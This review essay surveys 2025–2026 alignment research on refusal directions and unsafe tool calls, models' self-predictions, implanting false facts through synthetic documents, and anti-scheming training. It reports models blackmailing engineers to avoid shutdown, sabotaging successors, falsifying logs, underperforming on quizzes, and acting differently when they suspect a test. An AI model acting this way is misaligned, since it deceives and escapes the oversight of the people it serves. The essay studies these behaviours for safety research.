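The component along the refusal direction was weaker when the models had tools, except in Llama. In all five models, a weaker component predicted unsafe calls, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. But restoring the component stopped only a minority of unsafe calls in four models. This reduction came mostly from models not calling tools rather than making safer calls, and 80–96% of the remaining calls were unsafe.

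These experiments are a weak test of whether refusal in general governs calls, because the chosen direction didn't reliably control refusal even in chat, where ablating it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose the direction by its effect on refusals. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that ablation leaves a model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Qwen's results are especially hard to interpret because restoring the component stopped some unsafe calls, but ablating it also cut the share of prompts that led to an unsafe call from 46% to 23.5%. Part of the effect may therefore come simply from disturbing the model.

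The prompts also differed in wording. The versions with tools explicitly asked for particular tools, and this more direct request may explain some of the gap.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) computed a direction from actual refusals and compliant replies, so it tracks refusal better than a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and harmful requests that each named a relevant page. Compared with steering along a random direction, steering towards written refusal reduced the rate of tool calls by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes 3 and 5.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5 7B. In the other three models, the call rates left no room to detect an effect. The text-refusal direction can therefore influence tool calls, but its effect has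 to be measured separately in each model.

Their behavioural results also show that what models write can differ from the tool calls they make. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Mistral 7B, by contrast, fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of them, mostly from knowledge acquired in training. It would have ranked as the safest of the seven models if only tool calls had been measured.

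### When training on written refusals reached the calls

Nawal and colleagues also tested directly whether training on words changes actions. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls, and the test used different harmful requests.

In three models, the training clearly carried over to actions. The rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points from 90% in Mistral Nemo, by 54.8 points from 85% in Hermes 3 and by 19.6 points from 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. The models still made 95–99% of the calls needed for harmless requests. But many harmful calls remained, at roughly 30% of requests in the first two models and 50% in Llama.

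The other four runs can't show whether refusal carried over, because a model that can no longer use a tool will make no harmful calls with it. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls also fell, to 80.7%. Granite 3.1 and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

Among the three successful models, harmful calls fell most in Mistral Nemo, then Hermes 3, then Llama 3.1 8B, both under steering and after training. This is what one would expect if training on written refusals works best where refusal and tool use already share some internal mechanisms. But the order also matches how often the models made harmful calls to begin with, so the larger falls may simply reflect more room to improve. Three models with one training run each are too few to separate these explanations. The results do show that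 training on written refusals can change actions without any examples of tool use. Developers can also include tools in the training itself.

### What models say about themselves

Because nobody can test a model in every situation, researchers may ask it what it would do instead. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, treated such answers as predictions and checked them against the models' behaviour. They used 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, and nine tests of behaviours such as cheating, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when a user pushes back. The model also estimated this rate for each exam subject, and the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates showed how well it predicted where it was most likely to give in.

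| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The figure of 0.04 is low partly because some models denied that they would ever give in. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, estimated that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, and an answer that never varies scores zero. The last column averages several models' answers, which cancels some of their errors, so it is fairer to compare one model's answers at a time. When models saw the exact questions, their answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The answers seem to describe how AI assistants tend to behave, with almost nothing specific to the model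 that gives them.

This would be unremarkable if all models behaved alike. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The measured share was about 0.04 for exam ability, where models find the same subjects hard, but up to about 0.97 for tests of following company policies with tools. So in some tests there was plenty for a model to know about itself. However, the policy tests involve long interactions and the model saw only the start of each one, so it may have predicted poorly there partly because such interactions are hard to forecast.

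Naming the model consistently lowered the estimates of harmful behaviour. When models had only a description, their estimates for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. Training four models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict some of it, but also changed how they behaved, so their new answers partly described how they had behaved before the training.

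Other studies compare models with one another. Most earlier ones used personality questionnaires written for people, which may not suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 new questions about habits such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers. The models' answers were stable, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' writing was only 0.09. For caution, the correlation was −0.14, although human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but with only 25 models, even that could be chance.

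Contreras also found that models' descriptions of how responsive and engaged they are correlated more strongly with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). This difference comes from a single comparison that only narrowly reached statistical significance. If it holds up, developers who use AI judges to check a model's description of itself could conclude that it is accurate when people would disagree.

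Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared how 25 models said they give advice with the advice they gave. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. When a user had five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule, Grok 4 advised booking it, while all ten people asked about the same case preferred to wait.

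The midpoints of the two scales don't correspond, though. The comparison used dilemmas that divided people, and a fairly cautious adviser might choose the impulsive option in slightly more than half of them. Stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often didn't predict which models gave more impulsive advice.

### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a case where models' stated preferences predicted their behaviour very well. They asked five models which entity they preferred in every pair from a set of 72, and ranked the entities by the answers. In separate conversations, they asked the models for advice on donating to the same entities and gave them tasks that would supposedly earn money for those entities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the behaviour followed the stated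 ranking exactly.

| Behaviour | Correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Giving donation advice without refusing | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly | Positive in two models, negative in one, none in two |
| Completing complex tasks with tools | None found |

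The relationship weakens as the task becomes less like the original question. Asking a model which entity it prefers is almost the same as asking it which one a user should support, and both questions ask it to state a choice. Slama and colleagues also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their preferences. Answering a reading question correctly is a different kind of task, and the effects on it were small when they appeared at all.

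The questions also differ in whether an answer could be discreditable. Preferring one charity to another isn't, but Blandfort and Pawar often asked models how frequently they would lie or cheat. Post-training encourages a model to deny that, whatever it actually does. A strong correlation also doesn't require self-knowledge. If most models prefer the same entities, one model's stated preferences might predict another model's advice nearly as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies, including this one, lacked a comparison that would reveal this.

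The measured link between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on whether it can answer neutrally. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which is unrelated to the tool-call benchmark of almost the same name, compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in specific scenarios. The correlation was stronger when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, because this removed weak preferences. It fell to about zero or below when they could stay neutral in the scenarios, since many models then kept answering that it depends. A low correlation can therefore mean that a model declined to choose, not that it acted against its values.

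A model can have consistent preferences that don't influence its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of their other choices of the same kind, but the paper still reports a gap between preferences and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from questions with outcomes in strategic games. It used only the final round, where a player has no later moves to plan for, so planning ahead couldn't explain a mismatch. The preferences still didn't match the outcomes, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

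The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. Slama and colleagues found no sign that models did better at complex tasks for the entities they preferred. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Both results could be right, because persistence and success are different measures. A model might give up sooner when it dislikes the recipient, but only on tasks it would have failed anyway.

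## When training does change what a model treats as true

Training can change more than what a model says. A model that has learned to refuse a question usually still holds the answer, and a model's account of its own behaviour is often wrong. But researchers have also taught models false facts, which the models then used in code and calculations and defended in arguments. These changes hold up well under some of the tests that exposed shallower ones, though not under all of them.

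### Implanting a false fact

Most of this work relies on synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining data and treat the new fact as established. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that Kansas voters in August 2022 approved, by 52% to 48%, an amendment removing abortion rights, which they actually rejected.

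For each fact, the team wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. A language model then planned, wrote and revised about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The documents totaled about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per fact. The team mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because a model trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

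They compared this with two other methods. For the first, prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions asserting the fact, and the team kept the most effective one. The second, AlphaEdit, directly edited selected weights so that the model would give a new answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so the team had to break each story into separate claims, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

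### Three criteria of depth

Slocum and colleagues define the depth of a belief as how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the fact in related reasoning, whether it holds to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembles that of real knowledge.

The researchers tested related reasoning with tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. For example, a model taught the wrong temperature for baking cakes had to program a smart oven, explain safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers used another model to judge whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and dropped ambiguous answers. Models trained on documents and prompted models usually relied on the false fact unless it was absurd, while edited models mostly didn't.

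The team challenged the models directly in three ways. They told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. Models given the false fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to convince Claude of it. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens about its implanted facts, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

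Models did abandon an implanted falsehood when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But search results supporting the falsehood swayed the original model about as strongly, so this weakness isn't specific to implanted facts.

Probes of the model's internal representations, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. They also classified facts stated only in a prompt as true, even though models readily abandoned those facts under pressure, so this result is weak evidence that a fact has been deeply implanted.

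The team therefore built a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Implanted facts that escaped the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | All |
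| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. A false report of an event after the training data ended contradicts nothing the model has learned, so there is no reason to expect the model to represent it differently from a true report. The three earlier events are better evidence, because the documents had to override what the model had already learned. Even so, a probe that read more than weighted sums might have identified those events as false.

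If a probe flags an implanted claim as false, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. The team analysed one such probe and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a claim sounds. The generated documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected a quirk of style.

The obvious errors were also brittle in behaviour. A model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well implantation worked across all 24 facts.

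The old facts remain in the model after this training. While reasoning about cakes, Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F is common advice and then chose 450°F. Training had changed which temperature the model treated as true.

### Effects on actions and later training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used implanted facts to change what a model does. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

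The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. Both sets of documents discussed honesty, so the mention of honesty alone can't explain the gap. In an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. This gap may be smaller because the early version's behaviour depended less on what the grader rewards, rather than because its belief was weaker.

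The strongest evidence that trained-in beliefs are shallow comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become broadly misaligned, for example by cooperating with malicious users. Including a prompt during this training that describes cheating as acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, explaining that cheating helps developers find and fix flaws.

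The belief took hold, as measured by tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*. The model described cheating favourably, kept to this view in debate and approved more of its own cheating. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, where cheating earned the reward. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, while models that had never seen the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36 over five. A separation this complete would occur by chance about once in 126 times. So the documents made misalignment worse, although the same idea largely prevented it when given in a prompt.

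A second set of documents did change the effect of later training. It described cheating models as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their outcomes. After the model learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers, but learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association but don't easily override one formed in pretraining.

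That fits the results on obvious errors, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The two sets of documents differed in size and subject, and the set that failed taught a value judgement instead of a plain fact. It may also have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that it was meant to break. The experiment used one model, and its set of documents was probably small compared with those developers use to teach a model its constitution. The experiment does establish that a model can pass demanding tests of belief and then respond to later training in a way that nobody would have predicted from those tests.

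### Beliefs learned from first-person reactions

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models beliefs without stating them. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that core beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable, shape what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. For each of six such beliefs, they trained models on about 343 short reactions to the same set of everyday events, such as a late bus.

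They tested ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on 96 new situations. Each came with six possible replies, one for each belief. For a reply *r* of *n* tokens, the researchers computed

score(*r*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*r*ₜ | everything before it)

and counted the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* stops a reply from winning just by being short. Training had covered only immediate thoughts, so the main analysis used questions about other things, such as how the speaker copes or explains what happened. There, models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, up from an average of 16.7%.

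A general shift in mood explains only part of this. Among replies with the same positive or negative tone as the training, the trained belief accounted for 46–52% of choices, compared with 33% for an even split. Training on neutral reactions didn't reproduce the shift. "Unlovable" was an exception, because training on it raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable" itself.

During training, the system prompt told the model it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With no system prompt, or an ordinary assistant one, the shift kept 44–88% of its size. It also affected unrelated tasks such as factual questions. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained as "incapable" gave "I don't know" a probability of 10–20%, compared with 3–4% for models trained as "capable". Without that option, the two versions answered about equally many questions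 correctly. Training had therefore changed whether the model reported its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. The phrase "I don't know" can't have caused this, because it appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions.

Stating the belief in a prompt often had similar effects. These figures give the gap between the "incapable" and "capable" versions in percentage points, using the strongest of three prompts:

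| Model | "I don't know", after training | "I don't know", from a prompt | Giving up on hard problems, after training | Giving up on hard problems, from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.9 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 27.2 |

Prompts reproduced 14 of 16 effects across four tasks and four models. Wu and colleagues infer that the effects follow from the belief rather than from fine-tuning itself. That is reasonable, but it also means these tasks don't show that training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. In *Believe It or Not*, the difference between training and prompting appeared when someone challenged the model, and Wu and colleagues didn't test responses to contrary evidence.

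The result weakened further when the researchers allowed for the possibility that some replies had become likelier in any context. They subtracted each reply's score after the bare instruction "Say something". In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the shift to 6.1 points, and the shift no longer clearly favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Much of the shift therefore came from the model being more likely to produce certain sentences in general. A belief about oneself might well have that effect, but so would a habit of speech. The "I don't know" result is harder to explain as a habit.

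### Whether the model is only playing a character

Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly say that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it has one predicts what it does. They point out that this is hard to apply to language models because a model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. With an animal, we can infer beliefs from actions because we know roughly what it wants.

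Models also readily play characters, so a model that says the Earth is flat may not treat that as true. Smith and colleagues found that it can be difficult to tell role-play from a real change in what a model treats as true. When Gemini's instructions said it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. But when its instructions gave it a more theatrical role, such as a secret service agent, one request to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini again. They warn that a model that repeats an implanted fact may also be playing a role.

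Slocum and colleagues tested the simplest version of this objection by telling an untrained model to pretend that the false fact was true. It answered direct questions much as a trained model did, but it largely dropped the pretence when asked to scrutinise its reasoning, and held to it much less when a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the false fact was a subtle error or a false report of an earlier event, models trained on documents kept to it even then, unlike the model told to pretend.

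In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black applied similar tests to characters. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, then tested claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false. Their truth probe scored each claim on a scale set by ordinary statements:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

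A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. A comparison model had emergent misalignment, a side effect in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
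| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The longer training combined DPO, based on a written description of the character's outlook, with training on the character's reflections on itself. In the top row, the model seems to be acting, since it spoke convincingly as Darwin while its internal scores hardly moved. The other rows suggest a deeper change, but the comparison is rough. The misaligned model's probe score comes from claims about historical atrocities, not outdated science. The character-trained models still had the character's description in their prompts, so their answers don't show what would remain without it. The challenge was also only a mild remark that many experts disagree.

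These tests can't rule out that training turned the model's default character into one who holds the belief, because asking the model to stop pretending would then reveal nothing. But if that character relied on the false fact in every situation, the functional definition would count this as the model's belief. The possibility matters only where the old belief still has effects, as it did when the model that used the inverse cube law called that law false in someone else's text.

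### Why these changes went deeper than refusals

The best-tested explanation is variety in the training data. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. With more variety, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the fact much more in indirect reasoning. Qi and colleagues showed that variety also affects refusals, using examples of harmful answers that turn into refusals. Refusal training may therefore stay shallow partly because its examples are so similar.

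Generated conversations implanted facts about as well as documents did when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's. Adding a warning to each document that it was false reduced belief in the obvious errors but hardly affected belief in the more plausible facts.

An instruction to pretend made a much larger difference. When every training conversation began with one, the model no longer held the belief once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a part of the model used for role-play, but this is a guess. Training on refusals may have a similarly limited effect, because refusals nearly always follow a recognisable kind of request and the model can tie the new behaviour to that cue. None of these studies tested this possibility.

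The amount of training doesn't explain much by itself. Implanted facts typically needed 1 to 5 million tokens, yet Wu and colleagues got broad effects from a few hundred short replies. Who is speaking seems to matter more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same reactions shifted choices by 22.0 points when written as the model's own replies, 16.5 as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. These versions also differed in format, so the speaker may not fully explain the differences.

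A model's existing knowledge probably also affects how much training changes what it treats as true. This would help explain why training on a few hundred replies changed so much in Wu and colleagues' study, where no belief about the self dominated the models' choices beforehand, and so little in Sturgeon and colleagues' study, where the characters contradicted well-established science. The evidence is indirect, because no experiment varied only the strength of the old belief.

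The most obvious difference between false documents and refusals is that a false document gives the model an answer to replace the old one, along with reasons for it. None of these studies trained one copy of a model to refuse questions about a fact and another to accept a false version of it, with equally varied examples, so how much the replacement answer contributes is unknown.

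## Whether the change holds in new situations and when no test is suspected

Developers can test a trained model in only a small share of the situations it will face, and they usually write the training examples and the tests with the same problem in mind. A model may do well on these tests because it has learned what the developers intended, or because it has learned a narrower rule that also fits the tests. It may also have recognised that it was being tested, and may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

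### Why a good score on familiar situations is weak evidence

Training examples usually fit more than one rule. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with cheese preferences. The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on generated documents about a different model spec (a developer's description of how its model should behave). One spec attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

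The first model went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Both models would probably have scored equally well on a test about cheese, so telling them apart required an out-of-distribution test, which uses situations unlike those in training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their training against harmful behaviour had used ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it didn't carry over to a model that was reading a company's email and deciding what to send.

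Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of the training was tied partly to the Claude character rather than to the situation. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so stepping out of that character can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

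The team narrowed the gap by adding descriptions of tools to chat prompts used in training that contained harmful requests. The requests did not change, and the model had no reason to use the tools, but its behaviour in the agent scenarios improved noticeably faster during reinforcement learning. The transfer was still partial, as it was when written refusals carried over to tool calls.

### Training on the test and training on the reasons

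Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the behavior by training on near-copies of the test. They generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and kept only the transcripts in which it behaved well. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on these transcripts and measured how often it acted unethically in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

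| Fine-tuning data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with answers that reason about values | 29 million | About 3% |
| More near-copies of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the assistant shows the same good conduct but explains it differently. The researchers produced the better answers by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to value transparency and established rules. With these instructions, the model's answers weighed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the temptation. The researchers removed the instructions before training.

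In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the training data contains no case of an AI deciding whether to misbehave. Training on this advice still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on it also did best overall in a broader automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on near-copies had not reduced misbehaviour in held-out audits. Anthropic had also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies.

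One of the team's own comparisons indicates that most of the improvement came from the content of the answers, rather than from the unfamiliarity of the training data. The last step in making the advice was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all and worse than with the plain near-copies. The near-copies apparently never went through the same rewriting, which puts them at some disadvantage in the comparison between the two kinds of situation.

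The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published these scenarios, so they can't have recognised them from descriptions online. However, a model may still recognise that a scenario is staged without having read about it.

### Whether a model applies its developer's values to itself

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that implanted false facts so successfully, to teach models the constitution itself. A large set of these documents, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories involved blackmail, and many described ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used only environments meant to discourage harm. Training for coding or other abilities might have reduced it more.

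A model can memorise a constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that recalled the document better also blackmailed less, which is some evidence against mere memorisation. But the models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", which the team takes as a sign that they had not fully identified with the Claude character. The difference remained after training on good first-person answers and was still present in Opus 4.5.

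This fits the finding that documents are good at teaching facts. "Claude values honesty" is a fact about Claude, and a model can learn it as it learns facts about a politician. Asking the model about Claude's values may therefore test its knowledge of a document, while asking about its own values comes closer to what the training was for. Models predict their own behaviour badly, so neither question replaces a test of actions.

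Li and colleagues tested a method called model spec midtraining, which first trains a model on documents explaining the spec and then on chats that demonstrate the behaviour. In their test, an email agent discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to leak company data or endanger an employee. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone came close to these results. Training on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

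The chats consisted of a single question and answer, so the setting of the test was new, but the spec had covered its subject, discussing fear of termination at length and explaining why good ends don't justify harmful means. The advantage of the documents also shrank with more data. In Qwen3-32B, up to 80,000 chats with written reasoning brought misbehaviour close to zero without the documents. At that point the test was too easy to show whether one model had learned something deeper than the other.

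Li and colleagues also compared specs that shared the same five rules. After training on a spec that only stated the rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules lowered this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules lowered it to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is fairly good evidence that explanations limit how far a model can bend a rule in an unfamiliar situation, at least where bending the rule would protect the model itself.

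These successes haven't settled the matter even within Anthropic. In December 2026, Lindsey judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that the effects of training on well-chosen data can carry over to three staged scenarios and a wider audit, but don't claim that the effects carry over everywhere. They also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating.

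### Fewer covert actions and more talk of tests

Out-of-distribution tests deal with the problem of narrow rules, but if a model recognises that it is being tested, its behaviour may be weak evidence of what it does in ordinary use. This evaluation awareness complicates one of the most impressive results in the field.

Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, sabotaging work or deliberately underperforming on a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the method, in which a model learns to cite and apply written principles before it acts. The training environments covered a narrow range of situations, while the 26 tests covered a broader range that included software engineering, company work and strategic games.

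| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Stated awareness before | Stated awareness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Stated awareness is the share of runs in which the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation. By adding or removing such statements in o3's reasoning, the researchers found that reasoning about a test made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement might therefore come from the model noticing tests more often.

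The stated figures on their own leave little room for that. If *a* is the share of runs in which the model is aware, and *c* is the rate of covert actions in each kind of run, then

covert rate = *a* × *c*_aware + (1 − *a*) × *c*_unaware

Suppose o3 never acted covertly in runs where it mentioned a test. The original 13% rate of covert action then came from the other 97.7% of runs, 13.3% of which included a covert action. If training had only raised the share of runs that mention a test to 4.5%, the overall rate would have fallen to just 12.7%. Even if every run that mentioned a test after training would otherwise have included a covert action, these runs could account for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point drop.

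The doubt arises because the model may recognize a test without saying so. Under the same assumptions, recognition, stated or not, could produce the entire fall if it rose to about 97% of runs. The rates of stated recognition neither rule this out nor support it. The true improvement could therefore be anywhere from almost none to almost all of the measured fall, and the editing experiment shows only that awareness accounts for some of the fall.

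Apollo Research also tested whether the training could override a goal the model already had. The team first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which made it act covertly even in unrelated tasks. The anti-scheming training largely stopped this, but a more determined search still found cases where the model broke its principles to serve the hidden goal. The training therefore seems to have suppressed the goal without erasing it. This was also an easier test than the case people worry about most, because nobody had trained the model to resist correction.

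Later training for other abilities raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model also began to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions. The change was therefore fairly durable in these tests, though the model may have recognised them as tests.

### Awareness that a model does not state

Evaluation awareness can also rise without anti-scheming training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines an experimental run of reinforcement learning from the development of o3, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during the run. The paper uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For instance, a model might wonder about hidden checks on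 its code without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the model at the end of the capability training with the o3 that OpenAI released:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to hide values over a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a quiz so that OpenAI will deploy the model | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

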